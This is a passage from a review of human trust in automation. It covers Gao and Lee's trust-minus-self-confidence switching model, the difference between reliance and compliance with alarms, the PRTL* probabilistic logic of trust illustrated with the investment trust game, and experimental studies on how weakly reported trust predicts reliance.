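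Besides trust minus self-confidence, the model behind the high percentages included individual biases and, as Gao and Lee (2006) point out in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, the operator's previous use of automatic control. People tended to keep doing what they were already doing. The percentages therefore do not mean that trust minus self-confidence explains most of what operators did.

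Gao and Lee built this habit into a model of how the decision develops. Leaving out random variation, its main steps are:

new trust = (1 − *s*) × old trust + *s* × believed capability of the automation

preference = trust − self-confidence

Self-confidence changes in the same way as trust, but depends on the operator's beliefs about their own manual ability. The number *s* determines how quickly new information replaces old. The operator switches to automatic control when the preference rises above a threshold, and back to manual control when it falls below the negative of that threshold. Between the two, the operator stays in the current mode.

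Gao and Lee set *s* at 0.5 and the threshold at 0.27. Suppose an inspector using the detector trusts it at 0.90 and has a constant self-confidence of 0.85. The detector develops a fault, and the inspector comes to believe its capability is 0.50. Over the next three batches, trust falls to 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55, and the preference falls to −0.15, −0.25 and −0.30. The inspector trusts the detector less than themselves from the first of these batches, but switches to checking by hand only at the third, when the preference passes −0.27.

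When a technician repairs the detector, the inspector's trust rises back towards 0.90. The preference then returns to about +0.05, which is too small to cross the threshold, so the inspector keeps checking by hand. Their trust and self-confidence are almost the same as before the fault, when they were using the detector. A small random change in either might eventually make them switch, but one could not tell from the difference between the two ratings which method they were using.

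Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who had run a later version of the plant, which pasteurised orange juice. These operators tried to produce as much juice as possible without burning it, using automatic control, manual control or both. They completed 38 four-minute trials over three days. Growing faults affected the automation on some trials and the manual controls on others. The operators typically stayed in one mode for a whole trial.

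The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in the four conditions. In the condition where Gao and Lee varied the threshold, setting it to zero reduced this figure from 79% to 6%, because the simulated operators kept changing their decisions during a trial. This drop is strong evidence against a simple rule of relying whenever trust exceeds self-confidence. The model's overall fit is less impressive, because Gao and Lee chose its values partly by searching for ones that fitted the same data.

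In the simulations, the relationship between preference and use followed an S-shaped curve. When trust and self-confidence were equal, the chance of automatic control was 61%, which reflects a bias towards the automation. The chance rose to 95% when trust was 0.5 higher than self-confidence and fell to 11% when it was 0.5 lower. A graded difference between trust and self-confidence therefore led to a nearly all-or-nothing choice, except when the two were almost equal.

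The decision can also affect what the truster learns next. An inspector who has gone back to working by hand can see that the repaired detector has recovered only if it keeps classifying castings in the meantime. In Gao and Lee's simulations, operators were slower to return to automation whose performance they could observe only by using it. Gao and Lee suggest that this may explain why people quickly resumed using repaired automation in some experiments but not in others.

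Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, tested the comparison between trust and self-confidence in other settings. In a simulated warehouse, people used the automation more when they had higher trust and lower self-confidence. Making the work harder did not increase use, but it did not change self-confidence either, so this is consistent with the rule. When people had to detect hostile ships, use differed between the easiest and hardest of four difficulty levels, but Patton collected the ratings only at the end and so could not tell whether self-confidence had changed with difficulty.

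Another experiment with the ships found that perceived workload and changes in the difference between trust and self-confidence both influenced people's use of the automation. This makes sense if people want to save effort as well as succeed. An inspector may be sure of finding more cracks than the detector and still use it because checking every casting is exhausting. In the expected-value calculation, that effort would be subtracted from the value of working by hand.

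Comparing levels of trust may be less useful when someone has several advisers. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues had participants screen X-ray images with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and what they believed was another person. Participants often relied on neither. Among those who did rely on advice, people who liked the automation more than the human shifted towards it during the first half of the task. Later in the task, neither relative liking nor relative trust was significantly related to whose advice they followed. A general rule would have to explain how people choose between advisers and why they often prefer their own judgement.

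### The four combinations of trust and reliance

Trust, workload and risk can all influence whether people use automation, but use is hard to predict because these factors interact and individuals differ widely (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997, *Humans and Automation*). People can therefore trust automation highly without relying on it, or rely on it despite low trust.

Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as a case of high trust with reliance. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Trust is a likely cause, but habit could have had the same effect. An officer who has followed the same display on every voyage may keep following it without reassessing it.

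Lee and See's example of low trust without reliance is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost some of the controllers' benefits. High self-confidence could also explain the rejection, since an operator who thought the controllers fairly good but their own control better would have rejected them too.

The students who told Pal and colleagues that they avoided knowledgeable teaching assistants had high trust in them but did not rely on them. Asking for help had social drawbacks, which discouraged reliance just as having to set up the detector did. High stakes can have the same effect if the possible damage exceeds the truster's limit. Supervision can too. If a foreman insists on seeing a signed record of every hand check, the inspector will make the checks, however good they think the detector is.

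The same students relied on chatbots they trusted little. They considered the chatbots error-prone but used them late at night for lack of alternatives. A factory inspector might likewise rely on a distrusted detector because the plant manager ordered its use, or because the workload leaves no time to examine the castings. Supervision can also encourage reliance. An inspector who doubts the detector may still leave the batch to it if a second inspector will examine every part before it ships, because a missed crack would then do little harm.

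The cases where trust and reliance match are weaker evidence about trust than they seem. On the ship and in the paper mill, trust and the other possible causes favored the same outcome, so the outcome does not show which of them mattered.

### Responding to silence and responding to alarms

When a system gives warnings, people can depend on its alarms but not on the absence of an alarm, or the reverse. Patton follows Joachim Meyer's 2004 distinction between reliance and compliance. Reliance, in this narrower sense, means accepting that all is well when the system gives no alarm. Compliance means accepting that something is wrong when it does. Patton uses "dependence" as the general term for both.

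The inspector is relying on the detector, in Meyer's sense, when it lets a casting through and the inspector does not examine it. The inspector is complying when the detector diverts a casting and the inspector scraps it without looking. An inspector can reasonably do one without the other, even if the detector is equally accurate with cracked and sound castings.

Suppose that 20 castings in a batch of 1,000 are cracked, and the detector correctly classifies 95% of the cracked castings and 95% of the sound ones. It diverts 19 cracked castings and 49 sound ones, and passes 931 sound castings and one cracked one. So 99.9% of the castings it passes are sound, but only 28% of those it diverts are cracked. The inspector has good reason to leave the 932 passed castings alone and examine the 68 diverted ones. An observer who recorded only how the inspector handled diverted castings would think that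 the inspector had a low opinion of the detector, and would miss the inspector's reliance on it for the castings that passed.

Reliance and compliance also tend to be affected by different errors. Patton, citing Dixon and colleagues (2007), reports that people rely less on a system that often misses problems. False alarms reduce compliance, so operators respond to later alarms more slowly or not at all. The two effects may not be fully separate, since an inspector tired of false alarms could stop trusting the detector altogether.

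In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) studied compliance by asking 41 students to act as inspectors looking for enemy targets in simulated radar images, each shown for one second. After each image, a detection aid showed how confident it was that a target was present, except on some trials when it gave no advice. The researchers told some students that the aid was an advanced system with superior test scores, and others that it was obsolete and had done badly in tests.

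On poor-quality images, students who thought the aid was advanced were more likely to report a target than students who thought it was obsolete when the aid's stated confidence was 50% or 75%. At 75%, they reported a target on an average of 20.3 out of 24 trials, compared with 17.8 for the other group. Only 18 of the 24 should have contained a target, so the favourable description led students to report too many. On good-quality images, the description made no significant difference.

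That pattern fits the idea that people compare an aid with their own ability, since they needed advice more when they could not see well. But Spain and Bliss report no ratings of trust or self-confidence, so they cannot show that the description worked by changing either. They also measured compliance as the number of trials on which a student reported a target, which includes targets the student would have reported without advice.

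## A probabilistic logic of trust between agents

Comparing trust with a threshold requires a number for trust. An inspector deciding whether to leave the castings to a colleague must estimate that number without knowing the colleague's intentions, which may depend on what the colleague thinks of the inspector. Huang and colleagues designed Probabilistic Rational Temporal Logic, or PRTL*, to calculate trust in situations like this. It gives exact definitions to parts of Castelfranchi and Falcone's informal theory, and a computer can sometimes check these definitions against a model of the agents. Trust in PRTL* has a degree, whereas in Herzig's logic it is either present or absent.

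Either agent can be a machine. *Cognitive reasoning and trust in human-robot interactions*, an overview of the logic, addresses both how much robots should trust people and how much people should trust robots.

### Statements about time and chance

A temporal logic is a language for describing how a system changes over time. Ordinary logic can express that a casting is cracked, and a temporal logic can also express that the next casting will be cracked, that a cracked one will eventually arrive, or that the production line will keep running until one does.

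PRTL* extends an established temporal logic called PCTL*, which adds probabilities. In PCTL*, the formula

P≥0.99 (eventually *inspected*)

means that the casting will be inspected at some point with a probability of at least 0.99. A model checker is a program that takes a description of a system and a formula, and works out whether the formula is true of the system. Model checkers such as PRISM already do this for PCTL*. Huang and colleagues wanted to do the same for statements about trust, such as "Alice will eventually trust Bob to degree 0.7 to share the money".

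### The trust game

The formulas describe a stochastic multiplayer game with a set of states. In each state, every agent chooses an action, and the state and the chosen actions determine the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities can represent component failures and other events that the agents do not control.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the logic with a game from the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers. Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. Alice can withhold her money or invest it with Bob, who can turn the combined $15 into $40. He then either shares the $40 equally or keeps it all.

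| | Bob shares | Bob keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Alice invests | Alice $20, Bob $20 | Alice $0, Bob $40 |
| Alice withholds | Alice $10, Bob $5 | Alice $10, Bob $5 |

If both care only about money, Bob will keep the $40, so Alice should withhold her $10. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing only their own choice. But in experiments, most people invest.

Kuipers explained this by adding the value of Alice's trust to Bob's payoff. If Bob gains 5 by earning her trust and loses 20 by betraying it, sharing is worth 25 to him and keeping everything is worth 20. He does better by sharing, so Alice should invest. Huang and colleagues instead model the reasoning that leads Bob to share, including what he believes about Alice.

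### What the agents cannot see

In PRTL*, each agent has goals and one intention at a time. Goals are general attitudes that usually stay fixed, and an intention is a plan that determines how the agent acts. Alice's goal is either *active*, in which case she invests with probability 0.9, or *passive*, in which case she invests with probability 0.3. Bob is either an *investor*, who wants a long-term relationship with Alice, or an *opportunist*, who wants a quick profit. His intention is either to share or to keep.

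The history of a game therefore includes changes of mind as well as actions. Alice and Bob remember everything they have observed, but they see only each other's actions, not their goals or intentions. When Alice invests, Bob cannot tell whether she is active, in which case investing is usual for her, or passive, in which case it is less usual.

The agents fill this gap with preference functions. Despite its name, a preference function contains the probabilities that one agent assigns to another's goals and intentions, not a description of what an agent likes. These probabilities may come from past experience, social norms or personal attitudes. Bob initially thinks that Alice is active with probability 2/3 and passive with probability 1/3. Alice knows nothing about Bob's goals, so she gives *investor* and *opportunist* a probability of 1/2 each. She thinks that an investor would share with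 probability 3/4 and an opportunist never would.

### Belief as a probability over histories

At any point, several histories may fit what an agent has seen. The agent's belief in each of them is a conditional probability:

belief in history *h* = Pr(*h*) / sum of Pr(*h*′) over every history *h*′ that fits the observations

The probabilities on the right come partly from the agent's own preference function, so two agents with the same observations can have different beliefs. The table shows how Bob's belief changes when Alice invests.

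| Alice's goal | Bob's initial belief | Chance that she invests | Product | Belief after she invests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 2/3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 / 0.7 = 6/7 |
| Passive | 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.7 = 1/7 |

Bob's belief that Alice is active rises from 2/3 to 6/7, because an active Alice is three times as likely to invest as a passive one. If she had withheld her money, his belief would have fallen to 2/9.

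Huang and colleagues print Bob's initial belief that Alice is passive as 1/2, but their own numbers give 1/3. In a later example they swap the two initial beliefs and leave them unchanged after Alice invests. If the swap were intended, Bob would start with a 1/3 belief that Alice is active and reach 3/5 after she invests, which is too low for him to share.

Alice and Bob can also disagree about the probability of a future event. Before anyone acts, an active Alice gives a probability of 27/80, or about 0.34, to the outcome in which she invests and Bob shares. If Bob is an investor, he gives that outcome a probability of 0.7. Unlike Alice, he knows that he is an investor and that he would share if she invested.

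### Belief, competence trust and disposition trust

PRTL* has three operators for the truster's view of whether a task will succeed. Each one calculates a probability of success for every history the truster cannot rule out, and then averages these probabilities using the truster's beliefs. In simplified form, with *b*(*h*) for the truster's belief in history *h*, the calculations are:

belief = sum of *b*(*h*) × Pr(success after *h*)

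competence trust = sum of *b*(*h*) × the highest Pr(success after *h*) under any intention open to the trustee

disposition trust = sum of *b*(*h*) × the lowest Pr(success after *h*) under any intention the trustee may actually adopt

Belief is the probability the truster assigns to success, given what the trustee may intend. Competence trust is how likely success would be if the trustee chose the best available intention, whether or not they are willing to choose it. Disposition trust is how likely success would be under the worst intention the trustee might actually choose.

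A formula compares one of these numbers with a threshold. For example,

DT≥0.9 (Alice, Bob, next *Bob shares*)

means that Alice's disposition trust in Bob to share as his next action is at least 0.9. Replacing DT with CT gives the formula for competence trust. The formula for belief uses B and names only the agent who holds the belief.

Suppose an active Alice has invested and is waiting for Bob's decision. She has learned nothing about his goals by investing, so she still thinks he is equally likely to be an investor or an opportunist. Either type could share, but under the rules that Huang and colleagues give Bob, an investor will share at this point and an opportunist will keep the money.

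| Operator | If Bob is an investor | If Bob is an opportunist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence trust | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disposition trust | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Belief | 3/4 | 0 | 3/8 |

Alice is certain that Bob can share but not that he will, and the competence and disposition operators should capture this difference. The difference disappears for a simple machine. If the defect detector has only one program, its best and worst "intentions" are the same, so competence trust, disposition trust and belief are equal. The inspector may still be uncertain. Suppose they think that the camera is properly aligned with probability 0.9, and that the detector catches a given crack with probability 0.95 if the camera is aligned and 0.5 if it is not. All three measures are then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905.

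To test whether competence trust is at most *q*, PRTL* uses the intention that makes success least likely. An "at most" formula therefore means that the agent could keep the probability of success at or below *q*, though it is easy to misread as a limit on the agent's ability. For example, Alice's competence trust in Bob to share is both "at least 1" and "at most 0", because he is able to share and also able not to.

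When the truster can see everything, including the trustee's mind, it no longer needs the averages. Huang and colleagues prove that belief then reduces to the real probability of success, and that the trust formulas become statements about which intentions would achieve it. This fits Lewis and Weigert's view that complete knowledge would make trust unnecessary.

### Should Alice invest?

Alice receives $20 if Bob shares, nothing if he keeps the money, and $10 if she never invests. If she is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about the average amount she would receive, she should invest when

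*q* × $20 ≥ $10

so she needs the probability of sharing, *q*, to be at least 1/2. Her belief of 3/8 gives investing an expected value of $7.50, so she should withhold. To change her mind, she would have to think that Bob was an investor with a probability of at least 2/3, since 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2.

The other two numbers would lead to different decisions. With her disposition trust of 1/2, investing is worth $10, so she would be indifferent. With her competence trust of 1, it is worth $20, so she would invest. Competence trust is the wrong figure to use here because it assumes that Bob will do the best he can for her.

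In a preliminary 2017 version of the paper, Huang and colleagues have Alice invest only if her disposition trust reaches a threshold, for example 0.7, and say that the right threshold depends on the context. At 0.7, investing would be worth $14 on average, so she requires it to be worth at least $4 more than withholding. Other decision rules could justify a higher or lower threshold.

In the 2019 version of the game, Alice invests with probability 0.9 if she is active and 0.3 if she is passive, regardless of how much she trusts Bob. An active Alice therefore usually relies on him even though she expects to lose $2.50 on average. The logic can represent this because it keeps her trust separate from the act of investing.

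### Strong and weak dependence

Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish needing the trustee from merely being better off with their help, and Huang and colleagues define a formula for each. The truster strongly depends on the trustee, at level *q*, if

(belief is not ≥ *q*, but competence trust is ≥ *q*) or (belief is ≥ *q*, but competence trust is not ≥ *q*)

At a level of 1/2, Alice strongly depends on Bob to share, because she believes with probability only 3/8 that he will, but he could make sharing certain. At a level of 0.3, she does not strongly depend on him, because 3/8 is above that level.

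The part of the formula after "or" should cover a truster who expects success that the trustee could prevent, but it can never be true if the trustee's present intention is one of those open to them. The best available intention is at least as good as the present one, so competence trust cannot be lower than belief. If Alice became certain that Bob intended to share, her belief and competence trust would both be 1. By this definition she would not strongly depend on him at any level, even though she would still lose her $10 if he changed his mind.

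Huang and colleagues suggest another definition, without probabilities, which avoids this problem. The truster strongly depends on the trustee if the trustee can adopt one intention that lets the truster reach the goal and another that makes this impossible. Alice can get her $20 by investing if Bob intends to share the money, but nothing she does will get it if he intends to keep it. She therefore depends on him however confident she is.

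Weak dependence is defined by comparing two average probabilities of success. The first is the one the truster expects from the trustee, based on the truster's own estimates of the trustee's intentions. The second is the best the truster could achieve by changing their own intention. Suppose an inspector thinks a colleague will work carefully with probability 0.9 and carelessly with probability 0.1. The colleague would deliver a sound batch with probability 0.95 if careful and 0.45 if careless, so the inspector expects success with probability 0.90. If the inspector could achieve at most 0.85 alone, they weakly depend on the colleague. This is close to the comparison between trust and self-confidence that Lee and Moray proposed.

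### How beliefs change intentions

So far, the calculations have taken Bob's behaviour as given. Huang and colleagues derive it from his beliefs, in a step they call pro-attitude synthesis. "Pro-attitudes" is their term for goals and intentions together. The modeller attaches a condition, or guard, to each goal or intention, and the agent adopts it when the guard is true. Bob's guards are:

- If he is an investor, he intends to share when his belief that Alice is active is above 0.7, and otherwise intends to keep.
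- If he is an opportunist, he always intends to keep.

Bob's initial belief of 2/3 is just below the threshold. When Alice invests, it rises to 6/7, so an investor will share. Any initial belief above 7/16 would have been enough. By relying on Bob to share, Alice has made him willing to do so, and she would be wrong to judge his willingness only by what he thought of her before she invested.

A guard can also produce a number instead of true or false. The probability of each intention is then its guard's value divided by the sum of the guard values for all available intentions. If the guard values were 0.6 for sharing and 0.2 for keeping, Bob would share with probability 0.75.

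Guards may refer to trust, including one agent's belief about another's trust. For example, Bob might share only if he thinks it likely that Alice already trusts him. A modeller could list what Bob does after each possible history of a single game, but in a repeated game the number of histories grows with every round, and a few guards can replace a very long list.

The truster can also use guards to improve their estimates. The truster multiplies each probability in the preference function by the value of the guard they think the trustee follows, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If Alice knew the guards of an investor, her estimate that he would share after she invested would rise from 3/4 to 1. Her overall belief would rise from 3/8 to 1/2, and investing would just break even.

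### Disposition trust relies on hidden information

In the trust game, Alice's disposition trust (1/2) is higher than her belief (3/8), which is surprising because disposition trust assumes the worst intention that Bob might adopt. It is higher because belief is calculated from Alice's estimate that an investor shares with probability 3/4, while disposition trust is calculated from Bob's real intention strategy, under which an investor is certain to share.

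Alice cannot see that strategy. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that calculating her trust from it may be unrealistic, and that using her own preference function would perhaps be more natural. They kept the simpler definition partly because one agent may have beliefs about another's trust, and with the alternative, Bob would need to estimate Alice's estimates of him.

This is a serious weakness in a logic of cognitive trust, which is supposed to be the truster's subjective evaluation. Disposition trust reflects Alice's opinion of Bob's goals: if she thought he was an investor with probability 0.9, her disposition trust would be 0.9. But it cannot reflect a mistake she makes about how an investor or an opportunist behaves.

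A check for overtrust can miss such mistakes. In the 2017 version, Huang and colleagues imagine that an agency has rated Bob's trustworthiness from his investment record, and propose checking whether Alice's disposition trust is above that rating. Suppose the rating is 1/2, and Alice wrongly thinks that even an opportunist would always share. Her belief that Bob will share is then 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1 = 7/8, which is far too high, and she would invest. Her disposition trust is still 1/2, so the check would find no overtrust.

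The definition also doesn't account for how likely each of the trustee's intentions is. If an investor shared the money 99 times out of 100 and kept it once, his worst possible intention would still be to keep it, and Alice's disposition trust would fall from 1/2 to 0. Huang and colleagues therefore advise modellers to give each agent only one or very few possible intentions after any history. That makes the calculation more sensible, but it rules out many ordinary trustees, such as a colleague who is nearly always careful.

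Using Alice's preference function would solve both problems. But in this game, her disposition trust would then be 3/8 (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 0), the same as her belief, so a separate operator for willingness would add nothing. Trust would again be a subjective probability, as Gambetta defined it. Competence trust would still be distinct, because it concerns what Bob could do.

The existing definition may be more useful to a robot's designer, who knows how the robot chooses its intentions. The designer could calculate how much a user should trust the robot if the user understood its behaviour but was unsure which goal it had. The designer would need the user's own estimates to find out how much the user actually trusts it.

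### What a computer can check

To check a formula, the procedure first uses the guards to work out the agents' intentions after each history. It then updates the preference functions and tests whether the formula is true. Huang and colleagues prove that checking formulas in this way is undecidable, which means no program can give the right answer for every model and every formula.

The difficulty comes from beliefs that depend on an unlimited past. An ordinary model checker can explore a finite set of states, but an agent with perfect memory can keep forming new beliefs, even in a game with few states.

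The proof uses probabilistic automata, machines that read a word one letter at a time and move randomly between a finite number of states. Mathematicians already knew that no program can always decide whether some word gives such a machine a probability of at least, say, 0.6 of finishing in an accepting state. Huang and colleagues build a game with one agent, who sees the letters but not the machine's state. The agent's belief that the machine is in an accepting state equals the probability in the original problem. So no program can always tell whether this belief ever reaches 0.6, because such a program would also solve the original problem. The result holds even without guards or a second agent.

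Checking becomes possible for restricted versions of the logic, which Huang and colleagues call fragments. Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the problem's size. Polynomial time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. Exponential time can grow much faster, often doubling with each small increase in size. A problem in polynomial space needs memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, but it may still take exponential time.

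| Fragment | What it can express | Main restrictions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPRTL* | Trust within a fixed number of steps | No unlimited "always" or "until"; limited nesting of beliefs | At most exponential time; at least as hard as any problem in polynomial space |
| PRTL₁* | Trust in the long run | No guards; one truster; no beliefs about beliefs; no probabilities of future trust; limits on how beliefs can vary | Polynomial space, and as hard as any problem in that class |
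| PQRTL₁* | Whether a truster eventually becomes certain | Only formulas of one particular form; success must be permanent | Polynomial time |

BPRTL* is the most practical of these, and Huang and colleagues planned to implement it. Its algorithm stores the agents' past observations in each state, so the model grows exponentially with the number of steps in the formula. For a fixed formula, the complexity is polynomial in the size of the game. In a repeated trust game, a modeller could ask whether Alice will trust Bob to a certain degree within ten rounds.

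BPRTL* cannot express whether Alice will ever do so. PRTL₁* can express some such questions, but it does not allow guards, so Bob's intentions could not respond to his beliefs about Alice. None of the fragments covers long-run trust between agents who keep adjusting their intentions to each other, which is probably the most interesting case for people who work with the same robot for years.

PQRTL₁* covers formulas such as "whenever the task is complete, the truster will, with probability at least 0.9, eventually be certain that it is". This would suit an inspector waiting for confirmation that a batch has passed, but not most decisions to rely on someone, which people make without being certain.

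Huang and colleagues suggest letting agents forget observations after a certain time, so that they can't build up an unlimited history. This would make the problem decidable. It would also make the agents more like people, who tend to remember recent experiences better.

### Later work

A model checker for PRTL* would still need realistic numbers for the agents' estimates. The 1/2 and 3/4 in Alice's preference function are invented for the example. Huang and colleagues suggest that sensors designed to detect people's trust could provide these numbers and help test the model.

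*Modelling human-like decision making and social trust using probabilistic programming*, an Oxford doctoral thesis deposited in 2022, puts more emphasis on predicting behaviour. Its agents also have beliefs, goals and trust, but they are "soft" maximisers of expected utility, meaning they favour better options but do not always choose the best one. A soft maximiser in Alice's position would sometimes invest, even with a belief of only 3/8. An agent's utility can also include its own emotions and those of others, so if Bob cared about Alice's disappointment, he might share to avoid it.

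The thesis implements this model in WebPPL, a programming language for probabilistic models. The resulting library, *webppl cognitive agents*, can simulate the agents' behaviour or estimate their characteristics from data. A researcher could therefore use a person's choices to estimate their expectations instead of inventing them.

The thesis also reports an experiment in which people played the trust game against a bot, with the roles of investor and investee assigned at random. The model predicted people's behaviour as well as the best existing methods, and better in some circumstances. This supports modelling decisions with beliefs and social motives. The experiment does not test whether the competence and disposition operators of PRTL* match people's own judgements of ability and willingness. To test that, an experimenter would have to ask the players about each.

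Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah (2023) formalise trust differently. In *Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B*, they argue that trust should be verified from agents' present ability to deliver a result in a given context, not assumed from their past behaviour. Event-B is a method for building a system from an abstract description, adding detail in stages and proving that each stage is correct. They use it to model three concepts of trust, adding the agents' knowledge and runtime state in later stages. This approach is closer to competence trust than to an estimate of what the trustee will choose to do.

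*A Logic of Knowledge and Justifications, with an Application to Computational Trust* (2024) defines trust as a relation between two agents with respect to a property of the trustee. It combines a logic of agents' knowledge with a logic of their justifications. PRTL* calculates a degree of belief but does not record the reasons for it, so it cannot distinguish well-grounded trust from faith.

*Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (2025) covers trust in data, without probabilities. Two of its axioms are that beliefs that depend on no trusted data are true, and that anyone who trusts a set of data believes that the conclusions drawn by trusting it are correct. The logic is useful for reasoning about whether to accept information, such as the detector's log of last night's castings. Judging whether the detector can find the cracks tonight is a different problem, which requires an estimate of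 how it will perform.

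## How well trust predicts reliance in experiments

If trust leads to reliance, people who trust a machine more should rely on it more, and everyone should rely on it more when it improves. Psychologists have tested both predictions, mostly with students, drivers or pilots working on simulated tasks. They often find a relationship, but it is usually too weak to predict someone's behavior from the trust they report. Its strength also varies greatly with how researchers measure trust and reliance.

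### Ratings of trust and counts of reliance

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. The most widely cited questionnaire on trust in automation, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000, has 12 statements about trust and distrust that people rate on a seven-point scale. Filling it in interrupts the task, so researchers often wait until the end, when people may have forgotten how they felt earlier. A single question is quicker. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) asked drivers in a simulator eight times during each drive of about 15 minutes how much they trusted the system at that moment. This method can track changes in trust, but researchers can't tell from a low rating alone whether the driver doubts the steering or just dislikes giving up control.

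Researchers differ in which acts they count as reliance. The table applies four common measures to the inspector and the defect detector, and gives another possible reason for each behaviour.

| Measure | What the researcher counts | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Castings on which the inspector's verdict matches the detector's | The inspector would have reached the same verdict alone |
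| Switching | Disagreements after which the inspector adopts the detector's verdict | The inspector was unsure of their own verdict |
| Delegation | How often, or for how long, the inspector turns the detector on | The line is too fast for manual inspection |
| Reduced checking | Castings the inspector passes without examining them | The inspector is tired or distracted |

Agreement is especially easy to mistake for reliance. Suppose the inspector and the detector each classify 90% of castings correctly, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of castings, even if the inspector never looks at the detector's results.

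A researcher who measures switching avoids this problem by recording the inspector's verdict both before and after the advice. When the answer is a number, the equivalent measure is the weight of advice, which Scharowski and colleagues recommend treating as a measure of reliance rather than trust:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an inspector judges a crack to be 4 mm long, learns that the detector puts it at 8 mm, and settles on 5 mm, the weight of advice is 1/4.

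Some researchers instead ask people how much they relied on a machine. In an experiment in *When To Seek Help* (2024), people working with a robot rated their trust and their reliance after each part of the task. The two ratings tended to rise together, but the line fitted to them put reliance at 3.27 on an 11-point scale when trust was zero. This suggests that people rely to some extent even on a robot they distrust. However, someone who has just reported low trust may also report low reliance to seem consistent.

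### When researchers call behaviour trust

In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues reported an experiment in which a robot guided people through a building before a simulated emergency with artificial smoke and a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot in the emergency, although half had seen it guide badly minutes earlier. The researchers described this as overtrust.

The participants relied on the robot when they followed it, but this alone does not show what they thought of it. They may have assumed that the building's managers had put it there for emergencies, had too little time to think, or suspected that the fire was part of the experiment. Those who had seen the robot fail may have thought no less of it, or they may have had a low opinion of it and followed it anyway. Teaching people about the robot's limits might help in the first case but would probably do little in the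 second, and a researcher who records only behaviour cannot tell which case applies.

*Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (2025) describes an experiment in which 25 drivers sat in a simulated car that drove itself through a series of near-collisions. The researchers scored the position of the drivers' hands from 1, for hands resting away from the wheel, to 5, for at least one hand at the top of it. They took higher hands to mean lower trust. One group averaged 3.60 and the other 2.45, but two trust questionnaires showed no significant difference. The researchers concluded that questionnaires may miss aspects of trust that behaviour can reveal.

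But the researchers had told the group with the higher scores to keep their hands on the wheel, and told the other group only to be ready to take over. The difference in hand position may show only that the drivers followed instructions. Hand position was also mostly unrelated to the questionnaire answers. In the only significant correlation, drivers in the second group who held their hands higher reported less distrust, the opposite of what the researchers' interpretation implies.

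*A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* describes reliance as a "behavioral proxy measure for trust" but acknowledges that the strength of the relationship varies widely. Reliance is a useful proxy only if its other causes stay the same. In the driving experiment, the researchers changed one of those causes.

### Comparing more and less trusting people

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it. They found a low average correlation across people, so those who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. An earlier version of the review, in Patton's dissertation, covered 14 articles that measured trust with a questionnaire and dependence by how often people used the automation or agreed with it. In that version, the average correlation was .15,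 with individual results ranging from −.23 to .71.

A correlation of .15 means that differences in trust account for about 2% of the variation in dependence. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the more trusting of two randomly chosen participants will also be the more dependent one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if trust and dependence were unrelated.

The correlations varied widely between studies, with a standard deviation of .27. If every study had tested 40 people and the true correlation were always .15, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about .16. Unless most of the studies were much smaller, the relationship is probably stronger in some settings than in others. The average correlation may be slightly too high, because one paper reported a significant correlation for one type of dependence but gave no figure for another that was not significant.

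Some later studies found much higher correlations. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, asked 72 students to steer a simulated ship away from collisions while a decision aid recommended which way to turn. The aid was right on 28 of the 32 occasions when the ship needed to turn. At the end, the students rated how much they had trusted the aid to give accurate advice. These ratings correlated at .45 with how often they had followed its advice.

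In a second experiment, 56 students used an aid that was right on 24 of 32 occasions. The correlation between trust and compliance was .59 among students who could see the aid's confidence in each recommendation, and .67 among those who could not. With a correlation of .67, the more trusting of two students would also follow more of the advice about 73% of the time. Pharmer and colleagues still describe the relationship as weak, because this correlation leaves more than half the variation in compliance unexplained.

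Trust and compliance should match more closely here than in many other experiments, because the trust question concerned exactly the advice that the students had received and the researchers measured compliance over dozens of decisions. Ajzen and colleagues' review showed that both conditions help attitudes to predict behaviour. But the students rated their trust afterwards, and some may have inferred it from how often they remembered following the aid.

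Compliance in this experiment also had causes unrelated to the aid. The researchers had taught the students a navigation rule that favoured turning right. In the first experiment, the students followed 82% of the correct recommendations to turn right but only 61% of those to turn left. If the aid recommended turning right, a student who did so because of the rule still counted as complying with the aid.

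Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, found no significant relationship between trust and use among 17 US Army aviators. Each aviator completed four simulated flying sessions of about five minutes, managing four tasks at once, and could hand any of them to automation. The researchers measured the aviators' general tendency to trust automation beforehand and their trust in this system after every session. Neither measure predicted how long the aviators left the automation on, whether they turned it on unprompted, or whether they accepted a prompt to turn it on.

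The type of task and the workload predicted reliance better than trust did. The aviators turned on the automation unprompted in 59 of 68 cases for resource management, which needed constant adjustment, but in only 25 for communications. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they reported a heavier workload. This supports Lee and See's warning that workload can lead people to use automation whatever they think of it.

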